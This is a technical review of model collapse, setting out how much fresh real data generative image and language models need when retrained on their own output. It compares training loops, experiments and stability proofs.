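# How much fresh real data generative models need when they train on their own output

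## Training loops and the meaning of "share of real data"

A generative model learns patterns from examples, such as photographs or text, and produces new examples of the same kind. When developers repeatedly train new models on the output of older ones, the results can get worse with each round, as images pick up artefacts, text turns repetitive and unusual cases disappear. Researchers call this model collapse. Mixing in real data, which comes from the original source rather than a model, slows the decline and can stop it. Studies since 2023 differ on how much real data that takes, with answers ranging from any fraction above zero to more than 96% of the training set. Much of this variation arises because the studies use different training loops and define failure differently.

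The question arose because developers scrape much of their training data from the web, which now contains model output, often unlabeled. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) shows that LAION-5B, a web-scraped dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, contained pictures from four earlier image generators. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) asked what happens to successive versions of GPT once models like it write much of the text online. Some developers also use synthetic data deliberately, for instance in medicine, where real records are scarce and private.

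The minimum amount of real data matters because the supply of human-made data is finite, so developers cannot always add enough to outweigh the synthetic part. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) note in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that larger models need larger training sets, and that the stock of high-quality human data has not kept pace.

### One generation of a loop

A self-consuming loop repeats three steps, and one pass through them is a generation. Developers train a model on the current training set, sample new items from it, and build the next training set from those items and any other data they choose to include. The first generation trains on real data alone. Shumailov and colleagues describe each new training set as a mixture of data from the original source, data that the previous generation used, and the new model's output. The three proportions add up to one, and varying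 them gives most of the loops in the literature.

When sampling from a model, developers often favour typical, good-looking outputs at the expense of variety, which is called sampling bias. People who post only their best generated pictures introduce the same bias into the data on the web.

### Four things that can happen to the real data

Suppose the original dataset holds 1,000 real images and every model generates 1,000 more. The main loops then look like this:

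| Loop | Training set from the second generation on | Real share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | 1,000 images from the latest model | 0% |
| Fixed real data | The original 1,000, plus 1,000 from the latest model | 50%, always the same images |
| Fresh real data | 1,000 real images that no earlier generation trained on, plus 1,000 from the latest model | 50%, new images each time |
| Accumulation | The original 1,000, plus the output of every model so far | 50%, then 33%, then 25%, falling towards zero |

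Alemohammad and colleagues describe training loops with no real data, fixed real data and fresh real data. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) focus on the contrast between "replace" (discard all earlier data in each generation) and "accumulate" (keep it and add to it). They argue that replacement represents the web poorly, because nobody deletes the old web whenever a new model comes out. Accumulation also has a weakness, because it assumes that training sets and computing budgets grow forever. They therefore add a compromise in which the pool keeps growing but each model trains on a random sample of constant size from it.

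The categories overlap in practice. In one of their fixed-real loops, Alemohammad and colleagues kept 70,000 real photographs of faces and added 70,000 synthetic faces from every earlier model. The real share in generation *t* was 1/*t*, the same as in an accumulating loop. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) combines accumulation with fresh real data. Each new batch contains both real and synthetic items, everything stays in the pool, and the training procedure cannot distinguish the two kinds.

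### Where the errors come from

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error that can build up over the generations.

The main source of error is finite sampling. A training set of *M* items will usually miss anything that occurs less than once in *M* items. If the next model learns only from that set, it gives a missing item probability zero, and in a fully synthetic loop no later generation can bring the item back.

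Limited model capacity is another source of error. If the real data form two separate humps and the model can represent only one, it will put probability in the empty middle, however many samples it gets. On its own, this error is introduced only once, because the first model's output forms a single hump, which the next model can represent. It compounds only in combination with the other errors.

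The last source of error is imperfect training. Even with unlimited data, the learning procedure or its objective may keep the model from reaching the best fit its capacity allows. Extra capacity does not reliably reduce these errors, because a more flexible model can fit the real pattern more closely but also fit the noise.

### The simplest case: a bell curve

Finite sampling is enough to cause collapse, even without a neural network. Suppose we draw 100 samples from a bell curve with variance 1, then fit a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. The fitted mean is the samples' average, and the fitted variance is their average squared distance from it. Because the samples' average lies at their center, this average squared distance is slightly smaller than it would be from the true mean. For *n* samples, the expected fitted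 variance is (*n* − 1)/*n* times the true variance, which is 0.99 here.

Now draw 100 samples from the fitted curve, fit again, and repeat. Each generation multiplies the expected variance by another 0.99:

- after 10 generations it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90% of the original;
- after 50 generations, about 61%;
- after 100 generations, about 37%.

The curve collapses even when the variance formula is unbiased. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1 forever, but Shumailov and colleagues and Alemohammad and colleagues both proved that with unbiased estimates and a fixed sample size, the variance still goes to zero with probability 1.

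This happens because the errors multiply. If the variance rises by 10% in one generation and falls by 10% in the next, the average change is zero, but the variance ends up 1% lower, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Over many generations, almost every run narrows towards a single value, while a few runs with enormous variance keep the average up. For a version with a known mean, Xu and colleagues give the average squared error of the variance after *T* generations as (1 + 2/*n*)^*T* − 1, in units of the original variance squared. For 100 samples and 100 generations that is about 6.2, and it grows without limit even though the typical run is losing its variety.

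The mean of the curve also moves. If the variance stayed at 1, each generation would add 1/100 to the expected squared error of the mean, so after 100 generations the mean would typically be off by about one original standard deviation.

In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found that the number of generations before the spread vanishes grows roughly in proportion to *n*. They also studied a simple word-frequency model, in which a word that occurs 1,000 times in the original text has a better than 99.99% chance of surviving 100 generations. For a word that occurs 10 times, their lower bound on that chance is only about 10%. Rare cases disappear first, which Shumailov and colleagues call early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output has little variance left and hardly resembles the original.

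The one-dimensional example predicts a very slow collapse at realistic sample sizes, but Alemohammad and colleagues saw image models trained on 70,000 pictures per generation degrade within five generations. Either the other errors cause much of that degradation, or 70,000 is a small sample for something as complicated as a face. Sampling bias also speeds up collapse. If each generation samples from a curve with 90% of the fitted variance, that alone reduces the expected variance to 35% of its original value in ten generations. But Kazdan and colleagues proved that if each generation keeps the old data, the expected variance of the bell curve levels off above zero.

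### Measures of damage

Researchers can measure the variance of a bell curve directly, but they need indirect measures for images and text. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated pictures, and a lower value means that the two sets are closer. Precision measures quality as the fraction of generated images that lie near some real image. Recall measures variety as the fraction of real images that lie near some generated one. Sampling bias can raise precision while lowering recall, so a study that reports only one of them could miss the harm.

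The usual measure for text is perplexity, which indicates how badly a language model predicts a passage. A perplexity of 34 corresponds roughly to guessing among 34 equally likely next words. Shumailov and colleagues measured later models' perplexity on real text, where a rise meant that the models had got worse at the original task. They also scored the generated text with the first model. An increase in low-perplexity passages there was a bad sign, because it meant that the output was concentrating on what was already most probable under the first model.

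### What "how much real data" can mean

Studies express the mix either as the real share *p* or as the synthetic-to-real ratio *r*, where *p* = 1/(1 + *r*). The training set is 50% real at *r* = 1 and 67% real at *r* = 0.5, which means one synthetic item for every two real ones.

Papers use the letter λ for different quantities. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the ratio *r*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a review by Xie and Hu (2026), uses it for the synthetic fraction, 1 − *p*. Alemohammad and colleagues use it for sampling bias. So λ = 1 can describe a training set that is half real, a training set with no real data, or unbiased sampling from a model trained on any mix. Converting every result to *p* and *r* avoids the confusion.

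Even a clearly stated share omits, among other things, the absolute amount of data. A set of 100 real and 100 synthetic images has the same *p* as a set of a million of each, but the finite-sample error is very different. Kazdan and colleagues found that both the number and the proportion of real items affect a language model's performance.

It also matters whether the real data are fresh. A fixed dataset helps keep each new model close to the same real examples, but it always has the same gaps. A rare case missing from the original 1,000 images will still be missing in generation 50, whereas fresh real data can include it.

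The "share of real data" also depends on which data are counted. One experiment in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) used a pool of 32,768 original real images, 10,000 synthetic images and 10,000 fresh real ones. The newly added data were 50% real, the whole pool was 81% real, and fresh real images made up 19% of the pool. A summary could call any of these figures "the share of real data". Turgeman and Tirer track the third, which they calculate by multiplying the real share of the new batch by that batch's share of the whole pool. In an accumulating loop with batches of constant size, this figure shrinks over time even if every batch has the same real share, because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool.

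Finally, how much real data is enough depends on the goal. The weakest standard is that error should not keep growing. Alemohammad and colleagues use a similar criterion to define Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD), a loop whose expected distance from the real data grows with each generation. A loop can avoid MAD and still settle at a high level of error.

Under a stricter standard, a model must perform no worse than one trained only on real data. Whether it meets that standard can depend on how much real data the comparison model gets. Training on a mix of 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic images might give better results than training on the 1,000 real images alone, but worse results than training on 2,000 real images. The 1,000-image baseline suits a developer who has no more real data, while the 2,000-image baseline suits one who could filter out the synthetic images and replace them with real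 ones.

Another possible standard is convergence to the truth, meaning that the model's distribution gets arbitrarily close to the real one over successive generations. This standard is demanding about eventual accuracy but sets no limit on how long convergence may take.

The position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that these differences are large enough for researchers to disagree about whether the same results show collapse. A later version, *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*, counts eight distinct definitions in the literature. For the bell curve, the amount of fresh real data needed depends heavily on the definition. If all earlier data stay in the pool, the analysis by Turgeman and Tirer implies that the average error stays bounded without any fresh real data, but that the estimate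 converges to the truth only if fresh real data keep arriving.

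## Experiments with image and language models

The experiments that started the debate are from 2023. Most covered only five to ten generations and a few training mixes, and later work has qualified all of their findings.

### Image models trained from scratch

Alemohammad and colleagues worked mainly with two image generators. They trained StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs of faces and a diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step. They trained a new model from scratch in each generation.

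In the fully synthetic loop without sampling bias, FID rose while precision and recall fell. Within five generations, a faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces had become obvious, and by the tenth, the digits were illegible. With sampling bias, precision rose, but recall fell faster and FID still rose. After ten generations, the digits were easy to read, but each one looked nearly the same every time.

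The speed of the decline depends on the data and the details of the training. Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026), in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, also retrained diffusion models from scratch on only synthetic images. Their pictures of five animal groups lost most recognisable content within five generations. Their digits became repetitive but stayed recognisable for 100 generations, whereas Alemohammad and colleagues' digits became illegible in 10.

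When every generation of StyleGAN2 trained on all 70,000 real photographs plus synthetic faces, the same faults appeared, but more slowly. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that fixed real data only delays the decline. However, synthetic faces accumulated in this loop and the real share shrank, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened with a constant share.

In the digit experiment, the training set held 60,000 real digits and 60,000 from the latest model, so half the data was real in every generation, yet FID still rose. In a variant with sampling bias, the training set kept the output of all earlier models, which cut the real share to 10% by the tenth generation. That loop degraded more slowly than the one with 50% real data, presumably because the early models' output was still close to the real digits. A higher real share therefore did not guarantee less damage. Ten generations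 are too few to show whether the decline would continue or level off, and Bertrand and colleagues later proved that a loop with fixed real data can stay stable under certain conditions.

### Fresh real data and the threshold for synthetic data

Alemohammad and colleagues found that adding fresh real data at each generation kept the error from growing indefinitely. They trained each diffusion model after the first on 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 synthetic ones. FID converged to the same level within a few generations whether the first model had learned from 2,000 or 3,000 real digits. The error also leveled off for a 100-dimensional Gaussian with 100 real and 900 synthetic samples per generation, so by their definition a loop with 10% fresh real data avoided MAD.

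To judge that final level, they computed an effective sample size, which is the number of real items that a model trained only on real data would need to reach the same accuracy. Suppose a loop takes in 1,000 fresh real items per generation. An effective sample size of 1,500 would mean that the synthetic items are worth 500 extra real ones. At 700, the developers would do better to discard the synthetic items.

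In the bell-curve simulations, moderate amounts of synthetic data raised the effective sample size, because synthetic items carry information from the real data used to train earlier generations. Under sampling bias, synthetic data beyond a threshold pushed the effective sample size below the number of fresh real items. Stronger bias lowered the threshold. As the real data grew, the tolerable number of synthetic items levelled off, so the tolerable synthetic-to-real ratio shrank. Without sampling bias, synthetic data always seemed to help, but Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether that holds beyond bell curves. When every generation reused the same real data, synthetic items reduced the effective sample size in every simulation with more than 100 real items.

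A one-dimensional bell curve with a true variance of 1 shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose each generation samples with 90% of the fitted variance and trains on *r* synthetic items per fresh real one, so that real data makes up a share *p* = 1/(1 + *r*) of the training set. Ignoring random sampling error, the variance *v* settles where *v* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.9*v*, which gives *v* = 1/(1 + 0.1*r*). That is 91% of the true variance at *r* = 1 and 53% at *r* = 9. More data at the same ratio cannot remove this shortfall, because it depends only on *r* and the strength of the sampling bias.

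Synthetic items also reduce random error. For small *r*, this benefit is proportional to *r* divided by the number of real items, while the squared error from the narrowing is proportional to *r*². If we count errors in both the mean and the standard deviation, the two effects balance at roughly 600 synthetic items per generation, whether there are 10,000 real items or 100,000. So the training set must be about 94% real with 10,000 real items and more than 99% real with 100,000. If each generation samples with 70% of the fitted variance, the effects balance at fewer than 100 synthetic items.

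The simulations therefore give no universal percentage. The required share depends on the sampling bias, the amount of real data and the standard applied, which here is much stricter than avoiding MAD.

### Collapse with 3.3% synthetic images

The strictest result comes from *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse* (Bohacek and Farid, 2023). Bohacek and Farid retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model, on sets of 900 faces, 30 for each of 30 combinations of age, race and gender. After 50 passes through the set, the model generated new faces for the next round. They ran five rounds for each synthetic share of 100%, 50%, 25%, 10%, 3.3% (one face in each group of 30) and 0%.

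Every mix with synthetic faces slightly improved the images in the first round but led to badly distorted ones by the fifth. The all-real set caused no degradation, so repeated fine-tuning on a small dataset cannot by itself explain the damage. After retraining with 25% synthetic faces, the model also often put the same textures into pictures of unrelated scenes, such as a dog walker in a field of sunflowers.

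Bohacek and Farid say that Alemohammad and colleagues found harm when synthetic data made up anywhere from 0.3% to 100% of the training data. Those figures match the shares of real data in one of the bell-curve simulations, so Bohacek and Farid seem to have mistaken real shares for synthetic ones. Their own result does not depend on this, but the earlier work supports it less than they suggest.

The researchers tested two simple explanations for the collapse. Stable Diffusion's faces had more contrast and saturation than the photographs, so in one control they matched the colours of each synthetic face to those of a real one. In the other, they replaced synthetic faces that had obvious flaws. The model collapsed just as fast in both. They ran these controls on the fully synthetic set, so we don't know whether cleaner images would have prevented collapse with the 3.3% mix.

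Bohacek and Farid then took the model that had collapsed on 25% synthetic faces and retrained it for five more rounds on real faces only. FID returned to the level of the original model, although some faces still had visible artefacts. The mean CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, was 27.3 after these rounds, almost three of the original model's standard deviations below its mean of 35.1. These figures do not support Bohacek and Farid's statement that the CLIP score almost recovered.

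Bohacek and Farid do not establish what causes the collapse. The best-supported guess is sampling bias, based on a similar experiment by Yoon, Hu and colleagues in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024). They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for six generations on four sets of roughly 400 to 1,000 images. The guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, mattered more than any of the 11 other factors they examined. At the common setting of 7.5, colours became saturated and details exaggerated, and at 1.0, the weakest guidance, the pictures blurred. Image quality declined most slowly at 2.5 for drawings and 1.5 for photographs.

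At a guidance scale of 7.5, replacing half of the synthetic images with real ones barely slowed the decline, and even with 90% real images, FID doubled in six generations. Yoon and colleagues write that 5% synthetic images were enough to cause collapse in a set of Pokémon pictures and 2% in a set of celebrity faces. The captions under their example pictures give 10% and 5%, so the thresholds are uncertain, but they are close to Bohacek and Farid's result.

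Alemohammad and colleagues measure sampling bias on a scale from 1 (no bias) to 0 (no variety). A guidance scale of 7.5 corresponds to about 0.13, while the strongest bias in their own diffusion experiments was 0.5. Bohacek and Farid do not state their guidance scale, but it was likely 7.5. If so, their loop had far more sampling bias than those experiments. Rerunning their mixes at a guidance scale of 1.5 would test this explanation.

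Other features of the set-up may have contributed, though this is conjecture too. Every round of the 3.3% mix reused the same 870 real faces, so they added no new information. The set had only 30 captions, and one synthetic face per group was enough to attach the model's artefacts to every caption. Synthetic faces may also share a flaw that pushes the model in one direction, whereas real faces differ in many ways.

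Bohacek and Farid also appear to have kept retraining the same model, and carrying weights forward can speed up collapse. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran a language-model loop for 50 generations, both carrying the weights forward and restarting from the original model each time. Their logarithmic index of the variety of the model's answers fell about ten times as far when they carried the weights forward. Carrying weights forward cannot be the whole explanation for images, though, because Yoon and colleagues restarted from the original model in every generation and still saw collapse with a few percent of synthetic images.

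### Fine-tuned language models

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block with another 64 tokens. The continuations formed a dataset of the same size, and the next generation of the model trained on it.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on real text, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity on real test text rose by 20 to 28 points over nine generations. When they kept a random 10% of it in each generation, perplexity stayed in the thirties or low forties, which they call minor degradation. In one collapsed loop, the model responded to a prompt about medieval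 church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

People often cite this experiment as evidence that 10% real data is nearly enough, but the comparison has several weaknesses:

- The 10% came from the original dataset, so it was not fresh.
- The models trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) with the 10% and for only five without it, so the real data may not account for the whole difference.
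- The text came from beam search, a method that tracks the most probable continuations (five at a time here) and returns the best one. This is a strong form of sampling bias.
- Blocks of real text served as prompts, so some human writing influenced the synthetic data even in the loop that kept none.

Beam search tends to produce repetitive text, so Shumailov and colleagues also tried penalising repetition. The later models got worse and their perplexity doubled, so repetition alone does not explain the collapse.

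*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) avoids most of these weaknesses. Le used the same model and dataset but sampled without bias and without real prompts. Le also drew a new sample of real text in each generation, trained every mix for two epochs, and ran each loop five times. Perplexity started at 47.

| Real share | Perplexity after 10 generations | Rare words still in the training data |
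|---|---|---|
| 0% | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

Perplexity levelled off with all three shares of real data, so 10% was enough to stop the decline in quality. Even with 50%, though, perplexity remained about 11% higher than the first model's. There was no sharp threshold, and each extra portion of real data lowered perplexity by less than the one before.

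Le also measured sampling bias directly in the loop without real data. Keeping only the half of the samples that the model rated most probable left 5% of the rare words after ten generations, compared with 57% when keeping a random half.

The same share of real data can also lead to different outcomes, depending on whether each generation restarts from the pretrained weights or continues from the previous generation's weights. In a loop on recent research abstracts with 30% real text, models that restarted levelled off, while models that carried their weights forward were still getting worse after ten generations. Carrying weights forward helped in a test with 2,000 invented facts, because each generation added new facts to those already learned. With 30% real text, models that carried their weights forward answered 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 19% for models that restarted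 and 55% for a loop trained only on real text.

This advantage shrank when the facts changed. When 40% of them changed in each generation, the models that carried weights forward gave outdated answers 21% of the time, compared with 8% for those that restarted. New vocabulary also raises the need for real data. Le tested a simple word-sequence model trained on two nineteenth-century books. To keep 80% of the rare words that training on only real text would cover, the model needed about 30% real text if the source stayed the same and about 45% if the source changed completely in each generation.

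OPT-125m is tiny by current standards, and there is little evidence on larger models. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compares fully synthetic loops with loops that continue training on real text. After five generations, perplexity in the fully synthetic loop was 2.13 times that in the real-text loop for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for Gemma-2-2B, which has over ten times as many parameters. The models also differ in other ways, so size may not explain the difference in ratios.

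### Language models trained from scratch

In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a small GPT-style model from scratch in each of 50 generations. They used 10,000 logic expressions that evaluate to true, such as "not (True and False)", instead of ordinary text. A computer can check whether each generated expression is correct, so they could measure quality without relying on perplexity. They measured variety as the average number of edits needed to turn one expression into another, adjusted for length.

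In the fully synthetic loop, the share of correct expressions dropped by about 20% at first, then rose until every expression was correct by the sixth generation. Meanwhile, variety fell, and by generation 39 the model produced only a single expression. Briesch and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which favours probable tokens, so sampling bias probably contributed to both the rise in correctness and the loss of variety.

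They also ran a loop that kept all earlier data and added a new batch in each generation. The loss of variety after 50 generations depended on how much of each batch was fresh real data:

- with no fresh data or 1%, variety fell by about 36%;
- with 10%, by 22%;
- with 25%, by about 11%.

Briesch and colleagues concluded that fresh data can slow the decline but not stop it. Their results do not show that the decline would continue. A loss of 11% after 50 generations could also mean that variety was leveling off, as perplexity did in Le's experiment. Most of their results also come from a single run per setting.

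Two other experiments varied the share of real data used to train language models. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) covers training sets with up to 50% synthetic data and reports that performance held up when 10% to 20% was synthetic. But the training loops ran for at most three rounds, too few to reveal a slow collapse.

In *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), each generation of GPT-2 trained on 1,000 fresh real documents and a number of synthetic ones that grew by 200 each round. The real share fell to 50% after five rounds and would reach 33% after ten, but the number of fresh documents stayed constant and perplexity on real text improved over the generations. A falling real share therefore does not by itself make a model worse.

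## Mathematical conditions for stability

Unlike a short experiment, a proof can cover any number of generations, but only for a simplified model of the loop.

### Fixed real data

Bertrand and colleagues analysed a training loop that uses the same *n* real items in every generation. Each time, the latest model produces *rn* synthetic items and is then trained further on these and the real items. The loop discards older synthetic items, so the share of real items stays at *p* = 1/(1 + *r*).

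Their main theorem assumes unlimited samples, which removes finite-sampling error. Under that assumption, the loop is stable if

*r*(1 + *Lε*/*α*) < 1/2.

- *ε* is the distance between the real distribution and the closest one the model can represent. It is zero for a perfect model class.
- *α* measures how sharply the fit peaks at the best weights. If it is large, small changes to the weights make the fit clearly worse.
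- *L* measures how much the sharpness of that peak can differ between neighbouring data points.

"Stable" means that a model whose weights start close enough to the best ones moves back towards them, and that its error shrinks at a steady rate. For a perfect model class, the theorem bounds the remaining error after each generation at *r*/(1 − *r*) times the previous error. This factor is one third at *r* = 0.25 and reaches 1 at *r* = 0.5, where the guarantee ends. Even a perfect model class therefore needs more than two-thirds real data for the guarantee. The proof also assumes that *Lε* is smaller than *α*, so the bracket is always below 2 and a real share of 80% always meets the condition. (The paper's conclusion prints the condition with 1 in place of 1/2, which would wrongly lower the threshold for a perfect model class to 50%.)

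The condition is sufficient, but Bertrand and colleagues did not establish whether a similar condition is necessary. It is not necessary for a bell curve. With unlimited samples, the new mean is *p* times the true mean plus (1 − *p*) times the previous mean, where *p* is the fraction of real data, so the error in the mean is multiplied by 1 − *p* in each generation. At 10% real data, which is far outside the theorem's range, the error still falls by 10% per generation.

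A second theorem covers finite samples. It assumes that a single round of training gives a result close to what unlimited data would give, and that the gap shrinks as the dataset grows. The weights then stay near the best ones without reaching them, and the bound on their distance from the best weights grows very slowly with the number of generations.

Bertrand and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, and on FFHQ-64, a set of 70,000 faces at 64 × 64 pixels. In each generation, they trained on every mix for the equivalent of 20 passes through the real data. On CIFAR-10, their main diffusion model stayed stable at every ratio up to *r* = 1, or 50% real data. On the faces, it was stable below *r* = 0.5, or above 67% real data. At *r* = 1, FID could drift upwards, although the faces still looked about as good as those from a model retrained only on real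 photographs. The face result matches the theorem's limit of 1/2, but this may be a coincidence, since the CIFAR-10 model stayed stable well beyond that limit.

### The dispute over fixed and fresh data

Bertrand and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real data can be enough to keep training stable if the first model is good and real data makes up a large share of the training data. Alemohammad and colleagues had earlier concluded that a fixed set only delays the decline in quality, and that models trained repeatedly on their own output need fresh real data.

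The two sets of results do not strictly contradict each other. The loops in which Alemohammad and colleagues found that fixed real data failed to prevent decline had at least one synthetic item per real one, so the theorem does not guarantee their stability. They also trained every model from scratch, whereas Bertrand and colleagues fine-tuned each model from the last. A model trained from scratch may end up far from the best weights, and the theorem covers only loops that stay close to them. Twenty passes of fine-tuning change a good model only a little, so a decline might be slower and harder to see.

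Fine-tuning is not safer in general, though. In Gu and colleagues' language-model loop, carrying the weights forward made the loss of variety much worse. Running both designs on the same images at the same ratio would show how much the choice between them matters.

### Estimating a mean

We can compare fresh and fixed real data exactly on a much simpler task, estimating only the mean of a distribution with variance *σ*². Each generation's estimate is the average of *N* training items, a share *p* of which are fresh real data and the rest synthetic. For simplicity, we assume the synthetic items have the true variance *σ*² around the previous generation's estimate.

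The new estimate has two sources of error. Random sampling of *N* items adds *σ*²/*N* to the expected squared error. The synthetic items also pull the average towards the previous estimate, so the new one inherits a fraction 1 − *p* of the previous error. If *v* is the expected squared error, then

*v*(next) = *σ*²/*N* + (1 − *p*)²*v*,

and the error settles at

*v* = *σ*²/[*Np*(2 − *p*)].

The error levels off at 1.33 times *σ*²/*N* with 50% real data, 5.26 times with 10% and 50.3 times with 1%. With no real data, each generation adds another *σ*²/*N* and the error grows without limit. The final error rises steeply as the share of real data falls, but it does not jump suddenly at any share above zero.

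With 1% real data, the error takes about 115 generations to come within 10% of its final level. Ten generations after the first, the error is 10*σ*²/*N*, compared with 11*σ*²/*N* in a loop with no real data, so an experiment of that length could hardly distinguish the two loops.

If every generation instead reuses the same *pN* real items, the error also levels off, but at 3 − 2*p* times the level for fresh data, because the sampling error in those items never averages out. The table gives the final squared error in units of *σ*²/*N* and the error from averaging one batch of real items and discarding the synthetic ones.

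| Real share | Fresh real data | Same real data reused | Real items alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.26 | 14.7 | 10 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 150 | 100 |

As in the simulations of Alemohammad and colleagues, synthetic items reduce the error if the real data are fresh and increase it if the same real data are reused. But the error stays bounded in both loops, so Bertrand and colleagues are right, at least for this task, that stability does not require fresh data.

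*From Collapse to Improvement* contains almost the same recurrence for a simple model that predicts the next word from a fixed context. The model trains on a mixture of fresh real text and synthetic text, with no labels to tell them apart. If the training sets keep growing, the error falls to zero with any constant share of real text. The error still falls to zero if the real share shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* in generation *t*, as long as the training sets grow in proportion to *t*².

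*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar word model with fixed real data. It defines total collapse as the state in which the model always produces the same word in a given context. In a fully synthetic loop, total collapse is certain to happen eventually. With a large fixed real dataset, expected variety stays close to its original level even if synthetic items vastly outnumber real ones.

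Seddik and colleagues also asked how much synthetic data a loop can use if later models must stay close to the first one. For this stricter goal, their bound allows synthetic data to grow only with the logarithm of the amount of real data. They concluded that developers should use exponentially less synthetic data than real data, but the bound is very loose. Applying the fixed-data calculation above to their model shows that the expected squared distance from the first model never exceeds half of the first model's squared error, however much synthetic data the loop uses.

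### Giving real items more weight

These calculations weight every item equally. He, Xu and Cheng (2025) proved in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* that equal weighting is never the best choice for estimating a mean with fresh real data. The synthetic items all share the previous model's error, which a larger synthetic batch cannot average out, so each real item should get more weight than each synthetic one.

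Let *w* be the total weight on the real items and *k* the number of real items per synthetic one. With *n* real items per generation, the squared error settles at

(*σ*²/*n*) × [*w*² + (1 − *w*)²*k*]/(2*w* − *w*²),

which is smallest when

*w* = [√(*k*² + 4*k*) − *k*]/2.

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data (*k* = 1), the best weight for the real data is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, which is the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Each real item then counts about 1.6 times as much as a synthetic one.

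The formula agrees with the earlier calculation. Equal weighting at *k* = 1 means *w* = 0.5, which gives 0.667*σ*²/*n*. Since *n* is half of *N*, that equals 1.33*σ*²/*N*, as in the table. The best weight lowers this only to 1.24, but the gain is much larger when real data are scarce:

- with 10% real data, the best weight is 0.28 and the error falls from 5.26 to 2.82;
- with 1%, the best weight is 0.096 and the error falls from 50.3 to 9.6.

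He and colleagues define collapse as a long-run error that stays above some fixed level however large each generation's dataset is. By that definition, any constant positive weight on fresh real data prevents collapse of the mean. For the variance, the weight on real data must be above roughly 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of synthetic items, or the expected squared error becomes infinite. With 1,000 synthetic items, this threshold is about 0.1%, and any equally weighted mix with at least two real items exceeds it. The same best weight also holds for large samples when estimating the variance and in a broad family of regression models.

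To apply the weights, developers must tell real items from synthetic ones, for instance with watermarks or detectors. Turgeman and Tirer give a criterion for data not labeled as real or synthetic. The method also assumes that developers cannot keep old real data, perhaps because privacy law limits how long they may store it. Keeping it is better when possible, because averaging all the real data from *T* generations cuts the squared error to 1/*T* of the error from one batch, whereas the error under a constant weight levels off.

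### Guarantees for more complicated models

Estimating a mean leaves out the model's architecture and any sampling bias. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, accounted for architecture through a property they call recursive stability. A training loop is recursively stable if changing a single item in the original real dataset and rerunning the loop barely changes the output after many generations.

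Fu and colleagues measure failure by generalization error, the gap between a model's average loss on the real distribution and its loss on the mixed training set. A loop succeeds if this gap shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. They proved that a recursively stable loop with fixed real data succeeds if the real share, *p*, stays constant. In their bound, the accumulated drift from the real distribution is at most 1/*p* times the drift from one generation, but without real data it grows in proportion to the number of generations.

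A "constant" share of real data need not rise as the loop continues, but it can still be very large. Fu and colleagues applied the theory to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, that learn from examples in a prompt without changing their weights. The share of real data that guarantees recursive stability depends on the number of layers and on a limit on the size of the attention weights, which control how the model combines the examples. For six layers, their formula gives about 90% real data if the limit is 0.1. If the limit is 1, only about one item in 120 million can be synthetic. These figures come from a worst-case bound, so they do not show that transformers need that much real data.

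In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) bounded how much fresh human data a model needs if it chooses among a fixed list of outcomes, such as words. Each training round adds human and synthetic items to a growing pool in a constant ratio. Training succeeds if the model's probabilities settle near an equilibrium, which can differ from the human distribution if sampling is biased. They measured closeness with the Fisher-Rao distance, which is at its maximum whenever two distributions share no outcomes. The straight-line distance between two such distributions can be close to zero when there are many outcomes, so earlier bounds based on it looked too optimistic.

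The resulting threshold is high. Even if all *n* outcomes are equally likely, the guarantee requires more than 2*n*²/*T* human items per synthetic item, where *T* is the sampling temperature. At *T* = 1, which means no sampling bias, the ratio must exceed 8 for a coin flip (89% real data) and 200 for ten outcomes (99.5%).

Marchi and colleagues prove only that this much human data is enough, although they describe it as the minimum required. At *T* = 1 and without training error, their equation for the loop converges to the human distribution at any ratio above zero.

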